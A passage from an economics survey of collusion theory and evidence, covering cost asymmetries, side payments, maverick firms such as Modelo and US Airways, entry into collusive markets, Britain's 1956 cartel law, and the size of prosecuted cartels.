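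High-cost firms that sell nothing can also limit the collusive price. If a third firm in this market has a unit cost of €31, the other two can ignore it while they charge €31 or less. If they charged more, it could profitably undercut them, so they would have to give it a share of the market, and the critical discount factor would rise from 0.50 to 0.67.

### Paying a rival not to produce

Side payments change the problem because they let firms divide profits differently from production. In Miklós-Thal's model, the low-cost firm makes all the sales, then decides how much to transfer to each rival. A firm that undercuts immediately loses its payment. The table gives the critical discount factor for sustaining a price of €41 with unit costs of €1 and €11. With equal costs, the critical discount factor would be 0.50.

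| Punishment | Firms divide the sales | Low-cost firm sells everything and pays its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Price falls to the high-cost firm's unit cost | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Price falls to the low-cost firm's unit cost | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Only the last cell supports Miklós-Thal's most surprising result, that cost differences generally make collusion easier when firms can pay each other. The high-cost firm would earn €1,200 by undercutting, less than the €1,600 it would earn if costs were equal, so a smaller payment is enough to stop it from undercutting. The result also depends on the harsh threat. If the firms instead return to ordinary competition after one cheats, the threshold is 0.57, still higher than with equal costs.

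Some cartels have made side payments despite the risk of leaving evidence. Miklós-Thal cites dairies in Florida that paid one another not to bid for school milk contracts. In the lysine cartel, firms that sold more than their allotment had to compensate the others by buying from them. An undercover detective who posed as an executive in New York's trash-hauling cartel paid more than $790,000 in association dues and compensation to other haulers.

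Firms that cannot pay each other can take turns. In one of Miklós-Thal's examples, the low-cost firm makes all the sales at its preferred price in one period, and the high-cost firm does the same at its own preferred price in the next. This settles the disagreement about price, and the firms can sustain it if the discount factor is at least 0.62. If the discount factor is 0.75, the low-cost firm gets four-sevenths of its monopoly profit on average. Both firms can earn more this way than by dividing sales in the same proportions every period.

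Unequal firms may also disagree about whether to use side payments. *Profit-Sharing vs Price-Fixing Collusion with Heterogeneous Firms* (Hattori, 2021) compares collusion with and without them when two firms differ in both cost and patience. Joint profits are higher with side payments, but bargaining over the terms leads the firms to prefer different types of agreement.

### A leader that pays the running costs

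Organising a cartel, checking sales figures and dealing with outsiders costs money. In *Asymmetric Collusion and Merger Policy*, Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos (2007) assume that the most efficient firm leads the cartel and alone bears this cost, which is the same regardless of the firm's size. If the firms are equal, the leader's gain from collusion may be too small to cover the cost. If they are very unequal, the small firm will cheat. At moderate levels of inequality, the leader gains enough and the small firm still cooperates.

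Their numerical example has two firms with similar but not identical products and a discount factor of 0.9. When both produce at zero cost, each earns 0.36 per period under competition and 0.375 under joint profit maximisation, and the leader will pay at most 0.012 per period to organise collusion. As its rival's unit cost rises, the leader gains more from collusion, and when that cost reaches 0.36 the leader will pay up to about 0.019 (calculated from their formula). Above 0.36, the smaller rival cheats. If organising collusion costs 0.015, for example, equal firms cannot collude but moderately unequal ones can.

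This result depends on how the firms share the gain. It holds when they maximise joint profit or all raise their prices by the same amount. If they instead keep their market shares constant, the leader gains less as inequality grows, and collusion becomes harder. Ganslandt and colleagues acknowledge that real cartels often use constant shares, but they think cartels have reason to choose another rule, because this one has the odd effect that the small firm gains more than the large one.

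The ringleader of the European cartel in pre-insulated heating pipes, the engineering company ABB, fits their description of a leader. ABB had bought up pipe producers across Europe. It also spent heavily on trying to force an outsider, Powerpipe, out of the market, and lured away Powerpipe's managing director and other key employees with unusually generous salaries. ABB complained to the European Commission that it was paying for the industry's reorganisation while the other producers benefited without paying. Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos note in a related paper, *Asymmetric Cartels*, that many convicted cartels have a leader much larger than its rivals. That pattern also fits other explanations, for example that only a large firm may be able to threaten the rest.

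### Unequal duopolies in the laboratory

In theory, the effect of unequal costs depends on how firms share sales, punish cheating and pay each other. Experiments can show how people behave when they aren't told how to do these things. Mason, Phillips and Nowell (1992) ran duopoly games with equal or unequal production costs, and found that players were more likely to cooperate when costs were equal.

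Argenton and Müller (2012) questioned this result. In Bertrand duopolies with convex costs, where each extra unit costs more to make than the last, they did not find that unequal costs hindered collusion. Convex costs may explain the difference. If a firm that undercuts has to serve every buyer, it pays a high cost for the last units and so gains less from undercutting. In the €10 example, by contrast, a firm could double its sales at the same unit cost.

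Fischer and Normann (2019) studied the bargaining problem in experimental Cournot duopolies with unequal costs and no side payments. When participants could not communicate, they essentially played the one-off Nash equilibrium, as in the first row of this section's opening table. When they could, they colluded, and the high-cost firms gained at the expense of the low-cost ones. In another version, participants competed for the low-cost role instead of being assigned it at random, and those who earned it made higher profits. Standard bargaining theories did not predict the agreements well. The agreements evidently depended partly on what participants thought each side deserved, which none of the models in this section includes.

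In the experiment on price announcements described earlier (Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016), written chat had a larger advantage over announcements when the firms differed. Firms can use an announcement to propose a price, but unequal firms also have to negotiate over who sells how much.

### Which differences do reliable harm

Unequal capacity is the most reliable obstacle to collusion, at least when the largest firm's rivals cannot serve the whole market. A high-cost firm can wipe out a lower-cost rival's profit by pricing at that rival's cost, but small firms with too little capacity cannot threaten the largest firm in this way. Unequal product ranges and unequal capital have a similar effect, though the support for this comes from models, not experiments.

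Differences in unit cost or patience reliably undermine collusion only when firms can't negotiate an unequal split of the gains, which is usually the case in tacit collusion. A cartel can adjust quotas, rotate sales or disguise payments, and may even benefit from a dominant leader. A cost gap between two firms is therefore some reason for a competition authority to worry less about tacit collusion after a merger, but very little reason to think the firms haven't formed a cartel.

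## Maverick firms and outsiders to the cartel

The models in the last two sections mostly assume that every firm colludes, but real cartels rarely include every firm. *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (Bos and Harrington, 2010) cites a study of 54 well-known international cartels, 53 of which were incomplete. Some outsiders, called the competitive fringe, do a cartel limited harm. They sell the quantity that maximizes their profit at the cartel's price, which leaves the cartel a smaller but still profitable market. A maverick does more harm because its unusually strong incentive to compete prevents its rivals from colluding, or at least keeps their price well below the level they would otherwise choose. Being small or having low costs does not by itself make a firm a maverick.

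### Why outsiders earn more than members

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, gave the standard definition of a stable cartel. It is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. Both comparisons take into account that the price changes when a firm moves.

Their linear example, rescaled here to euros, has ten identical firms. Buyers demand 1,000 units minus ten for every euro of the price. Each unit costs a firm more to make than the one before, with the tenth costing €10 and the fiftieth €50. An outsider produces until its last unit costs as much as the price, so at a price of €52 it sells 52 units. A cartel of k firms predicts how much the outsiders will sell at each price and sets the price that maximizes its profit from the remaining demand. That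 price is 20,000/(400 − k²) euros. Each member's profit is 25 times the price and each outsider's is half the square of the price, so outsiders earn more whenever the price is above the competitive level of €50.

| Firms in the cartel | Price | Profit per member | Profit per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €50.00 | – | €1,250 |
| 2 | €50.51 | €1,263 | €1,275 |
| 3 | €51.15 | €1,279 | €1,308 |
| 4 | €52.08 | €1,302 | €1,356 |
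| 9 | €62.70 | €1,567 | €1,965 |
| 10 | €66.67 | €1,667 | – |

Only the cartel of three is stable. A member that left would earn €1,275 instead of €1,279, because the price would fall, and an outsider that joined would earn €1,302 instead of €1,308. In a cartel of all ten, a member could raise its profit from €1,667 to €1,965 by leaving, if the other nine carried on without it.

The stable cartel has three members in any market of this kind with at least four firms. It raises the price to €58.18 if there are four firms, but by only about one cent if there are a hundred. If there are only three firms, they all join and charge €66.67. Every firm gains from the cartel, but each would rather stay out and let the others run it. Stigler made the same observation about mergers in 1950, writing that a promoter can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

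d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that some stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite, though it may be tiny. They did not show that stable cartels stay this small with other cost and demand curves. They also assumed that members never cheat on one another, so the result covers only the decision to join.

### Large firms join and small ones stay out

Bos and Harrington's model includes both the decision to join a cartel and the threat of a price war. Firms with different capacities choose prices repeatedly, and cartel members divide their sales in proportion to capacity. Outsiders charge slightly less than the cartel and sell everything they can make, so they also benefit from the cartel price.

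One of their examples, again converted to euros, has two firms with a capacity of 40 units, three with 20 and three with 10. Production costs nothing, buyers take 100 units at a price of zero and one fewer for each euro added to the price, and firms are very patient. If the two largest firms form a cartel, the outsiders sell their full capacity of 90 units, and the cartel earns the most by charging €5 and selling the five units buyers still want. Each member earns €12.50, while an outsider with half its capacity earns €100. The members still stay, because if either left, the outsiders could serve every buyer and the price would fall to zero.

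An outsider with 20 units would raise the price to €15 by joining, but it would sell only three units and earn €45. But if two of these firms merge, the new firm has 40 units and earns €208 inside the cartel, slightly more than the €200 it would earn outside.

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Cartel members | 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40 |
| Price | €5 | €25 |
| Profit of each of the two original members | €12.50 | €208 |
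| Profit of an outsider with 20 units | €100 | €500 |
| Profit of an outsider with 10 units | €50 | €250 |

A larger firm has more reason to join the cartel because its joining raises the price by more and it gives up a smaller fraction of its sales. Firms that are small enough never join. Bos and Harrington therefore expect mergers between mid-sized firms to help collusion most. They simulated 100,000 markets of nine firms with random capacities and found that a merger of two mid-sized firms raised the price by an average of 1.7% of the most any buyer would pay. A merger of two of the three largest firms had no effect, because both would have been in the cartel anyway.

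The cartel could try to win over a small firm with a larger quota, but the increase would have to be large. In the example after the merger, the remaining firm with 20 units would need at least 41% of the cartel's sales, more than any member twice its size would get. Bos and Harrington think cartels avoid such offers because the other members would then demand new terms too. The risk of fines may also keep small firms out. Sokol summarises a later paper in which the same two economists add a competition authority to their model and find that small firms that would have belonged to the most inclusive stable cartels no longer do.

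Outsiders can gain substantial market share when a cartel keeps prices high. Bos and Harrington report that Chinese suppliers stayed outside the vitamin B1 cartel, whose share of the world market fell from 70% to 52% in its first three years.

### What would make a firm refuse

This theory explains fringe firms better than it explains mavericks. In the example, the two firms whose refusal would destroy the cartel have the most reason to join, and the firms with the most reason to stay out are too small for their refusal to matter much. If a firm could profit from collusion but prevents it by refusing to join, it must have a reason that this theory doesn't cover.

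Low cost is the most commonly mentioned reason for a firm to be a maverick. As the previous section showed, rivals can often win over a low-cost firm by giving it a larger market share, so low cost makes a firm a maverick mainly where firms cannot negotiate. Kwoka, Batkeyev and Hummel (2020), in *Endogenous Maverick Behavior*, point out that every industry has a lowest-cost firm, but few have a recognised maverick.

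Spare capacity matters more when the firm also has a small share of sales. Suppose a firm sells 5 units but could make 30, while its rivals each sell half of what they could make and have enough capacity to serve every buyer without it. By the formula from the section on capacity, the firm's critical discount factor is 1 − 5/30, or 0.83, against 0.50 for its rivals. It could sell six times as much by undercutting them, and it has little collusive profit to lose. A firm that sells 5 units and can make only 5 is part of the fringe, because it could not sell more by undercutting.

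Rivals can sometimes persuade an impatient firm to collude in the same way. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, derives a collusive path on which the less patient firms start with the largest market share and gradually cede it to the more patient ones.

A firm with a different business model is harder to win over with concessions, because it may disagree with its rivals about which prices should rise. In 1989, John Kwoka modelled a maverick as a firm that uses its assets more aggressively than its rivals, and showed that removing it through a merger can make the whole market more cooperative. He and his co-authors later conceded that the model does not explain why a firm would choose this strategy.

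### Finding the firm that sets the limit

*Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion* (Baker, 2002) defines the maverick as the firm that constrains prices when coordination is incomplete. Suppose three firms collude tacitly, and the highest prices at which each would keep to the collusion are €50, €45 and €40. The price will be €40, and the third firm is the maverick. If the third firm's limit rises to €42, the market price rises to €42, but raising the first firm's limit to €55 has no effect on it. Removing the maverick raises the price only to €45, because the second firm then sets the limit.

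Kwoka and colleagues list three ways in which Baker proposed to find such a firm.

- An authority can look for the firm that starts price cuts or refuses to follow price increases. This identifies a maverick only after the fact, and it can mistake a free rider for one, since fringe firms also undercut the cartel.
- It can compare how the market responds to outside shocks. In the example, a change in the third firm's costs should move the price, while a change in the first firm's should not. This is the closest match to the definition, but it requires a suitable shock.
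- It can look for traits such as low cost and spare capacity. These are visible in advance, but many firms that have them cooperate.

Some economists have concluded that authorities should drop the concept of a maverick. Others define a maverick by a calculation that does not rely on the firm's past behaviour. In Loertscher and Marx's model, as described by Kwoka and colleagues, a firm is a maverick if a given group of suppliers would profit from coordinating only if the firm is absent. *Coordinated Effects in Merger Review* similarly measures the risk of coordination by whether each firm in a group would gain from dividing up the market.

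### Modelo and American beer prices

Modelo, the Mexican brewer of Corona, was a maverick with expensive products. In the year to September 2011, a 12-pack of Corona Extra cost $13.02 on average in American supermarkets, against $10.02 for Bud Light. The US Department of Justice sued in 2013 to stop Anheuser-Busch InBev (ABI), the brewer of Bud Light, from taking over Modelo. It said that each year ABI announced its price increase first, its largest rival, MillerCoors, followed to a significant degree, and Modelo resisted. Modelo had a "Momentum Plan" to gain market share by narrowing the price gap between its beers and the domestic ones.

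These were allegations in a lawsuit, but price data support part of the account. After Miller and Coors combined their American businesses in June 2008, the prices of their beers and ABI's rose abruptly by similar amounts, while the prices of Corona and Heineken stayed on their earlier trend. Miller and Weinberg (2017) found it difficult to explain ABI's increase as ordinary competition unless ABI's costs had risen a great deal.

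*Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers* (Miller, Sheu and Weinberg, 2021) models the routine. In the model, ABI proposes an amount to add to the prices that the firms would charge if they competed. The other domestic brewers adopt it as long as none would gain by undercutting, and Modelo and Heineken set whatever prices earn them the most. The estimated amount was $1.20 per 12-pack in 2007 and $1.80 in 2010.

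In 2007 Coors limited how high the colluding firms could set prices. Colluding raised its profit by 25% over the competitive level. Undercutting the others would have raised it by 35% until they retaliated, and at a higher collusive price undercutting would have been the better choice. By Baker's definition Coors was therefore the maverick, even though it went along with the price increases and Modelo resisted them. The merger with Miller removed this limit and accounts for $0.51 of the $0.60 rise.

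Modelo held prices down as an outsider. In a simulation in which ABI buys Modelo, the added amount on domestic beers rises by $0.40 and the price of Modelo's own beers rises by $3.39. Even if the merger cut costs enough to prevent any price increase under ordinary competition, domestic beer prices would still rise by $0.32. The purchase did not go ahead in this form because a settlement transferred the American rights to Modelo's brands to Constellation, a wine and liquor distributor.

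The model assumes that ABI and its followers collude and that Modelo does not, so it measures how much buyers gained from Modelo's refusal but doesn't explain it. Modelo plausibly refused because it had only about a tenth of the market, so it stood to gain more from taking customers than from higher prices for everyone. The estimates also imply that firms give the future a weight of only 0.26, far below what interest rates would suggest. Miller and colleagues think slow retaliation, short price wars or fear of antitrust penalties could explain this.

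### An airline that depended on connecting flights

*Coordinated Effects in the American Airlines-US Airways Merger* (Turner, 2024) tested whether a business model can make a firm a maverick. US Airways' hubs were well placed for changing planes, but few people wanted to start or end a trip there. On many routes its connecting flights therefore competed with rivals' nonstop flights, and its "Advantage Fares" programme priced them up to 40% below the nonstop fares.

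Turner estimated demand and used it to calculate how easily the four large traditional airlines could sustain collusion. US Airways had the least incentive to collude before its 2013 merger with American. The merger made collusion easier to sustain because the combined airline depended less on connecting flights. In simulations where US Airways had an ordinary network, the merger had no significant effect, even though it reduced the number of airlines from four to three.

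This is good evidence that a particular firm can matter more than the number of firms, at least for the incentive to collude. The evidence on whether the airlines actually colluded is weaker. Fares at the large traditional airlines rose by about 3% relative to other carriers after the merger, but Turner notes that reduced competition or changes in demand and costs could also explain this. The Department of Justice had pointed to the unusual network in its complaint before the merger went through, so the choice of maverick does not rest on hindsight.

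### When a maverick stops being one

Kwoka and colleagues treat maverick behaviour as a choice that depends on a firm's size and costs. In their numerical example, rescaled to euros, buyers demand 100 units minus the price in euros. A small firm produces at no cost up to its capacity, and a large firm produces at €20 a unit. If the small firm competes, it sells its full capacity, and the large firm sets the price that maximises its profit from the remaining buyers. If they cooperate, they charge €60 and share the joint profit in proportion to sales.

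| Small firm's capacity | Its profit if it competes | Its profit if it cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €550 | €450 |
| 20 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| 30 | €1,350 | €1,650 |

The small firm competes while its capacity is below 20 and cooperates once it grows past that. With a smaller cost advantage, it switches at a lower capacity, about 14 if the large firm's unit cost is €10 instead of €20.

The refusal depends heavily on how the firms share profits. With a capacity of 10, the two firms earn €1,775 in total if they compete and €1,800 if they cooperate, so some division of the €1,800 would leave both better off. The small firm refuses only because sharing profits by sales gives the other firm part of the gain from its lower costs. The model therefore fits tacit collusion better than it fits a cartel that can bargain.

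Southwest Airlines, perhaps the best-known maverick, has followed a similar path. Its cost per seat-mile was 28% below the average of the traditional airlines in 2002, but only 7% below it in 2014. It cut nearly a tenth of its domestic departures between 2007 and 2012, although the recession gave every airline a reason to do so. Comparing routes gives better evidence. Southwest lowered fares by 21% where it had less than a quarter of the passengers, and by a further 8.9% where it had between a quarter and a half. The further reduction was only 7.4% where it had between a half and three-quarters, and there was none above that.

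The American mobile telephone market shows how hard it is to apply the idea of a maverick to a firm that is about to change. The Department of Justice successfully opposed AT&T's purchase of T-Mobile, partly because the market would lose T-Mobile's disruptive behaviour. It later let T-Mobile merge with Sprint, partly on the theory that Dish would become the new maverick after receiving most of the assets the merging firms had to sell. Kwoka and colleagues object that the department never explained how Dish would take over that role. In their model, a small firm without a cost advantage has no reason to act as a maverick, so Dish would have needed lower costs than its rivals as well as the assets.

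## Entry and how the number of firms responds to collusion

The outsiders in the previous section were already in the market when the cartel formed, but a high price also attracts new firms and keeps weak ones in business. The number of firms in a market therefore depends partly on whether they collude. The puzzle is that if anyone can enter, new firms should keep coming until no profit is left, and collusion would gain its members nothing.

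### Ten firms sharing a monopoly

Suppose each firm in the €81 market also pays a fixed cost of €150 per period, such as factory rent. The table shows what each firm earns after this cost. The fixed cost doesn't change the critical discount factor, because a firm pays it whether or not the firm colludes.

| Firms | Profit per firm, full collusion | Profit per firm, Cournot competition | Critical discount factor |
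|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €650 | €561 | 0.53 |
| 3 | €383 | €250 | 0.57 |
| 5 | €170 | €28 | 0.64 |
| 6 | €117 | −€19 | 0.67 |
| 10 | €10 | −€97 | 0.75 |
| 11 | −€5 | −€106 | 0.77 |

If the cartel gives every newcomer an equal share, firms enter until there are ten, compared with five without collusion. The ten colluding firms together earn €100 per period, less than the €139 that five competing firms would earn, because nearly all the monopoly profit goes to the fixed costs of unnecessary firms. Buyers pay €41 instead of about €14.

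*Unprofitable Cartels* (Symeonidis, 2024) explains why firms might collude anyway. They gain until entrants arrive, and after that they would lose by returning to competition. In the example, each of the ten firms would lose €97 per period until enough of them had left the market.

Each entrant also makes the agreement harder to keep. With a discount factor of 0.70, seven firms can hold the price at €41 and eight cannot. In a Cournot market collusion weakens gradually, because ten firms could still sustain a price of about €37 and earn €8 each. Entry therefore becomes unprofitable before collusion fails.

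Under Bertrand competition, three firms can collude at the same discount factor, but if a fourth enters, the price falls to €1 and every firm loses its €150. *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* (Vasconcelos, 2008) quotes the economist Massimo Motta, who expects each admitted entrant to attract others until collusion becomes unsustainable. But a fourth firm that foresaw the collapse would stay out, and the other three would keep earning €383 each. Entry breaks such a cartel only if the entrant misjudges how many firms can sustain the agreement, or if it can profit before the others react. For example, a firm that charged €40.99 for one period and then left would earn about €1,450.

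### What an entrant expects

A firm deciding whether to enter should consider what it will earn afterwards, which may not be clear from the current price. In *Entry, Sunk Costs, and Market Structure*, MacLeod (1987) studied a market in which all firms can enter, leave and change their prices in every period. In the 1986 version of the paper, he rejects Baumol, Panzar and Willig's 1982 argument that such freedom drives profits to zero. He also found that spending on equipment useful for only one product does not generally deter entry. Entry is necessarily deterred only when leaving the market takes time, plausibly because the entrant must then stay in the market during any price war.

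In *Competition, tacit collusion and free entry* (MacLeod, Norman and Thisse, 1987), firms enter as long as they could cover their costs under competition, and then collude on price. In the €81 market, entry therefore stops at five firms, which earn €170 each. The weak point is that a sixth firm would earn €117 as a full member at the collusive price of €41, so it stays out only if it believes that its arrival would end the collusion.

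Incumbents can try to make that belief true. In Harrington's *Collusion and Predation under (Almost) Free Entry* (1989), as Vasconcelos summarises it, incumbents threaten punishments harsh enough to make entry unprofitable and so keep the joint monopoly profit. In the example, a return to Cournot competition would keep out a sixth firm but not a third, which would still earn €250. Two incumbents would need to threaten a price war with prices well below the Cournot level. In a 1991 paper, Harrington considered incumbents that either admit the entrant at once or give up colluding.

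*Sustainable Collusion in Oligopoly with Free Entry* (Friedman and Thisse, 1994) showed that incumbents can profit without keeping anyone out. The newcomer starts on terms only slightly better than competition would give it, and its share grows until it equals the incumbents'. The market then holds no more firms than could survive without collusion, which is five in the paper's example. A sixth firm would gain too little from these terms to cover its costs. The solution assumes that the incumbents can agree on a schedule of rising quotas and that the newcomer trusts them to honour it. Both are much easier for a cartel than for firms that cannot talk.

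### Admitting an entrant or fighting it

Cartels usually accommodate entrants. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow surveyed 16 major cartels in 2004 and, Symeonidis reports, found that entry occurred and the cartel accommodated it in 10 of the 12 cases with relevant information. Fighting entry with a price war is particularly risky for an illegal cartel because, as Vasconcelos points out, an entrant that earns nothing has a strong reason to report the cartel to the authorities.

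Each incumbent also prefers that the others cut their prices to deter entry. In the €81 market, keeping out a sixth firm saves each of five colluding firms €53 per period, but a firm that leaves the price cuts to the others gets the same benefit without the cost. Das Varma and DeStefano (2022) therefore treat deterring entry as a public good among incumbents. A merger between two incumbents increases their effort to deter entry, because neither can then rely on the other to do it.

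The threat of entry can sometimes help collusion, plausibly because bankrupting a rival is worth less if another firm can take its place. In Wiseman's *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, a price war can bankrupt a firm for good. If no new firms can enter, then under some conditions patient firms start a price war at once and fight until at most one is left. In the model in *A dynamic oligopoly with collusion and price wars*, firms find it hard to collude when one of them is likely to leave soon.

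### Growing markets

Growth helps firms collude, but it can also attract entrants. *Demand Growth, Entry and Collusion Sustainability* (Capuano, 2002) compares the expected profits to a mirage, because they draw competitors in and disappear once the competitors arrive. Vasconcelos showed that expected entry can prevent collusion before the entrant arrives. He modelled two incumbents that choose quantities, return to Cournot competition if either cheats, and will admit a third firm once it pays a one-off entry cost.

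For example, suppose demand in the €81 market grows by 3% a year and the interest rate is 10%. At the current market size, and before subtracting the €150 fixed cost, the entrant would earn €533 per period if the firms colluded and €400 if they competed. If collusion has broken down, the entrant therefore waits until the market is a third larger, which takes about ten years.

In the year before the entrant is due, an incumbent that keeps to the agreement earns €800, then €533 in every later year as one of three colluding firms. An incumbent that cheats earns €900 that year, €711 a year for the ten years in which two firms compete, and €400 a year after that. Allowing for growth and interest, cheating is worth about €8,990 and keeping to the agreement about €8,650. A smaller degree of collusion would also fail, because an incumbent earns more in the early years of the punishment than it would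 by sharing the market with a third firm. By backward induction, the incumbents cannot collude in any earlier year.

Once the third firm has entered, the three could easily hold the monopoly price. Growth of 5% a year would also solve the incumbents' problem, because the entrant would then wait only about six years to enter. With an interest rate of 10%, the incumbents can sustain some collusion before entry if growth exceeds about 3.3% a year.

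The result depends on the mild punishment. Correia da Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos (2015), in *How should cartels react to entry triggered by demand growth?*, allowed the harshest credible punishments and found that collusion is easier before entry than after, whether firms choose prices or quantities. In a related working paper, *Cartel stability and profits under different reactions to entry in markets with growing demand*, they found that incumbents may even prefer competition to collusion. A possible reason is that two competing firms can earn more than three colluding firms, as in the example, where they earn €711 and €533 each.

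There is little evidence on how demand growth affects collusion. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* cites a 2003 study by Symeonidis, which suggests that collusion is more sustainable when demand grows moderately than when it declines, stagnates or grows rapidly. Neither the simple argument that growth helps collusion nor Vasconcelos's model, in which very fast growth restores collusion, predicts this pattern.

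### Britain after the 1956 cartel law

In the mid-1950s, price-fixing agreements covered nearly half of British manufacturing. They were legal, but courts would not enforce them. The Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1956 required firms to register their agreements and defend them before a new court. According to Broadberry's (2003) review of Symeonidis's book *The Effects of Competition*, firms had registered 2,240 agreements by the end of 1959, expecting the court to be lenient. The court struck down the first agreements that year, and most industries then abandoned theirs. In many industries, firms exchanged price information instead, and competition did not return until the mid-1960s.

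Symeonidis compared two groups of industries, 38 that had colluded and 55 that had not. The table gives averages per industry, counting only firms with at least 25 employees. The margin is value added minus wages and salaries, as a percentage of sales.

| | Formerly collusive industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, 1958 | 198 | 169 |
| Firms, 1973 | 133 | 152 |
| Margin, 1958 | 17.6% | 19.4% |
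| Margin, 1973 | 21.3% | 22.3% |

After controlling for other influences, he estimates that the end of collusion reduced the number of firms by about 15–20% and had no significant effect on long-run profitability. Symeonidis (1999), in *Price Competition and Market Structure*, used narrower industry categories and found that the combined market share of the five largest firms rose by 14.7 percentage points between 1958 and 1975 where collusion had ended, and by 7.4 points elsewhere. He attributes about 6 points to tougher competition.

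His explanation matches the €81 example. Most of these cartels had not kept entrants out, so their members were earning little above their costs. The Monopolies Commission found restricted cartel membership in only four of 14 collusive industries it investigated in the 1950s. When collusion ended, prices and profits fell, some firms merged or closed, and the survivors' margins recovered. In the example, the price would drop from €41 to about €8 with ten firms, then rise to about €14 with five.

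The finding on profits is less certain than the one on the number of firms. The main estimate is that the change had raised margins by 1 point by 1973, with an error range (calculated from the reported statistics) of −1 to +3 points, which rules out a large fall. But industries that colluded may have differed from the others in ways that also affected profits. A second estimate that tries to correct for this has an error range of about −7 to +5 points, so it rules out much less. The data also measure profit before fixed costs, while the theory is about profit after them.

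A further test supports the explanation. Where a cartel had kept entrants out, its members had profits to lose, so the end of collusion should have reduced margins and closed few firms. Across the formerly collusive industries, margins fell more or rose less where fewer firms disappeared. Symeonidis estimates that the change in margins was 3.3 percentage points lower in an industry that lost no firms than in one that lost 40% of them, a gap of almost a fifth of the average margin in 1958. He found no such link in the industries that had never colluded.

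### The wallpaper cartel

A British wallpaper cartel lost its protection against entrants. For much of the 1950s, Wall Paper Manufacturers (WPM), which had about 70% of the market in 1958, had agreed on retail prices with two other manufacturers and a large merchant, and distributors had committed to buy only from cartel firms.

The firms gradually abandoned these restrictions, and the chemical company ICI entered in the early 1960s. WPM's market share fell from 79% in 1962–63 to 52% by 1977, while ICI's reached 25% by the late 1970s. The number of British producers rose to 12 in 1968 and 15 in the mid-1970s, although sales grew only modestly. Profit margins fell from about 25% in the 1960s to 20% in the early to mid-1970s, while the average for all manufacturing stayed at about 22%.

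This suggests that exclusive dealing had protected the cartel's profits better than the price agreement alone would have. It does not prove that entry broke the cartel, because ICI arrived while the restrictions were lapsing. The vitamin B1 cartel, by contrast, lost market share to outsiders while it was still operating.

### Comparing industries by their number of firms

A researcher comparing British industries in 1958 would have found more firms on average in those that colluded, and almost no difference in concentration. This would not have ruled out an effect of the number of firms on collusion, because collusion had probably increased the number of firms, which would hide any tendency of smaller groups to collude more easily. In the €81 market with free entry, there are ten firms under collusion and five under competition, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that larger groups collude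 more easily.

Other differences between industries also make the effect of the number of firms hard to isolate. Symeonidis found that industries that use a lot of capital per worker are more concentrated and also more likely to collude. A researcher who ignored this could mistake the effect of capital for an effect of the number of firms.

Estimates of a cartel's overcharge have a related problem, because they depend on how many firms the competitive benchmark includes. In the example, the overcharge is €33 if the benchmark is the price that the cartel's members would have charged under competition. It is €27 if the benchmark is the higher competitive price after the surplus firms have left.

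Laboratory experiments avoid these problems because the experimenter sets the number of firms. Researchers studying real industries need a change that comes from outside the industry. The 1956 Act changed collusion in this way, so they can use it to measure how collusion affects the number of firms. To measure how the number of firms affects collusion, they would need an outside change in the number of firms, such as a new licensing rule that lets in more competitors.

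## What prosecuted cartels show about numbers and size differences

The British industries in the previous section show that counting firms across whole industries can be misleading. Case files on cartels punished by courts and competition authorities give more direct evidence, because they list the members and often describe how the agreement worked. The typical cartel in these files has five to eight members, often of very different sizes.

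### Larger cartels and their trade associations

Hay and Kelley (1974) studied price-fixing cases that the US Department of Justice won or settled between 1963 and 1972, according to *An Experimental Test of Tradeoffs between Discount Rates and Number of Firms* (Feinberg, Husted and Waskiewicz, 2017). Fraas and Greer (1977) and Posner (1970) counted the members in other sets of American cases. The table takes their results from *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) and, for trade associations, from *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010).

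| Study | Median members | Mean members | About ten members or fewer | Trade association involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and Kelley | 7 | 7.3 (without four cases of 50 or more) | 79% | 29% |
| Fraas and Greer | 8 | 16.7 | 60% | 39% |
| Posner | 6 to 10 | 29.1 | 64% | 44% |

The means are well above the medians because a few cartels had dozens or hundreds of members. Posner's cases from 1920 to 1934 had more than 50 members on average, and without them his mean falls from 29 to 20.

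Trade associations were involved mainly in the large cartels. Among the international cartels of the 1990s, an association or a government helped to run every cartel with more than about six members. Similarly, Connor (2011) found that cartels with support from a third party had a median of 11 members, compared with four for those with no known third party.

In a large group, a firm cannot tell from its own sales whether a rival is cheating, as in the dice example, but an association can help. Most members of the European cartonboard cartel sent regular reports on orders, production, sales and capacity use to Fides, a company in Zurich, which sent back the totals. Each member could then work out its share of the market. If its sales fell but its share did not, demand was weak and rivals had not taken its customers.

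However, not every association that lobbies effectively can sustain a cartel. In *Trade Associations*, Levine, Mattozzi and Modica argue that an association's discipline can sustain one only if expanding output is costly for its members, because otherwise the temptation to cheat is too strong.

### Do larger cartels break up sooner?

The case files do not support the prediction, made in most of the theory so far, that larger groups find an agreement harder to keep. Posner found that 52% of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted six years or more, against 64% of larger ones. With only 28 larger cartels, the margin of error on this 12-point gap, calculated from his counts, runs from about −9 to +33 points, so the gap is weak evidence either way. Hay and Kelley found that most cartels that lasted at least ten years were in highly concentrated markets, but they had too few large cartels to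 test the effect of the number of members. Dick (1996) studied legal American export cartels and found that those with more members lasted significantly longer.

The most detailed test is *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, which covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. On average, the cartels lasted 8.1 years and had 7.4 members, with a range of two to 35 members. Levenstein and Suslow estimated how a cartel's features affected its chance of breaking up in a given year. They treated breakups that authorities caused separately from "natural" ones, in which members defected, quarrelled or lost the market to outsiders. The number of members had no significant effect on either kind, even when they split the cartels at five firms, the dividing line in Selten's model. They add that every earlier comparison of cartels also found no effect, but their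 own survey includes Dick's result, which did show one.

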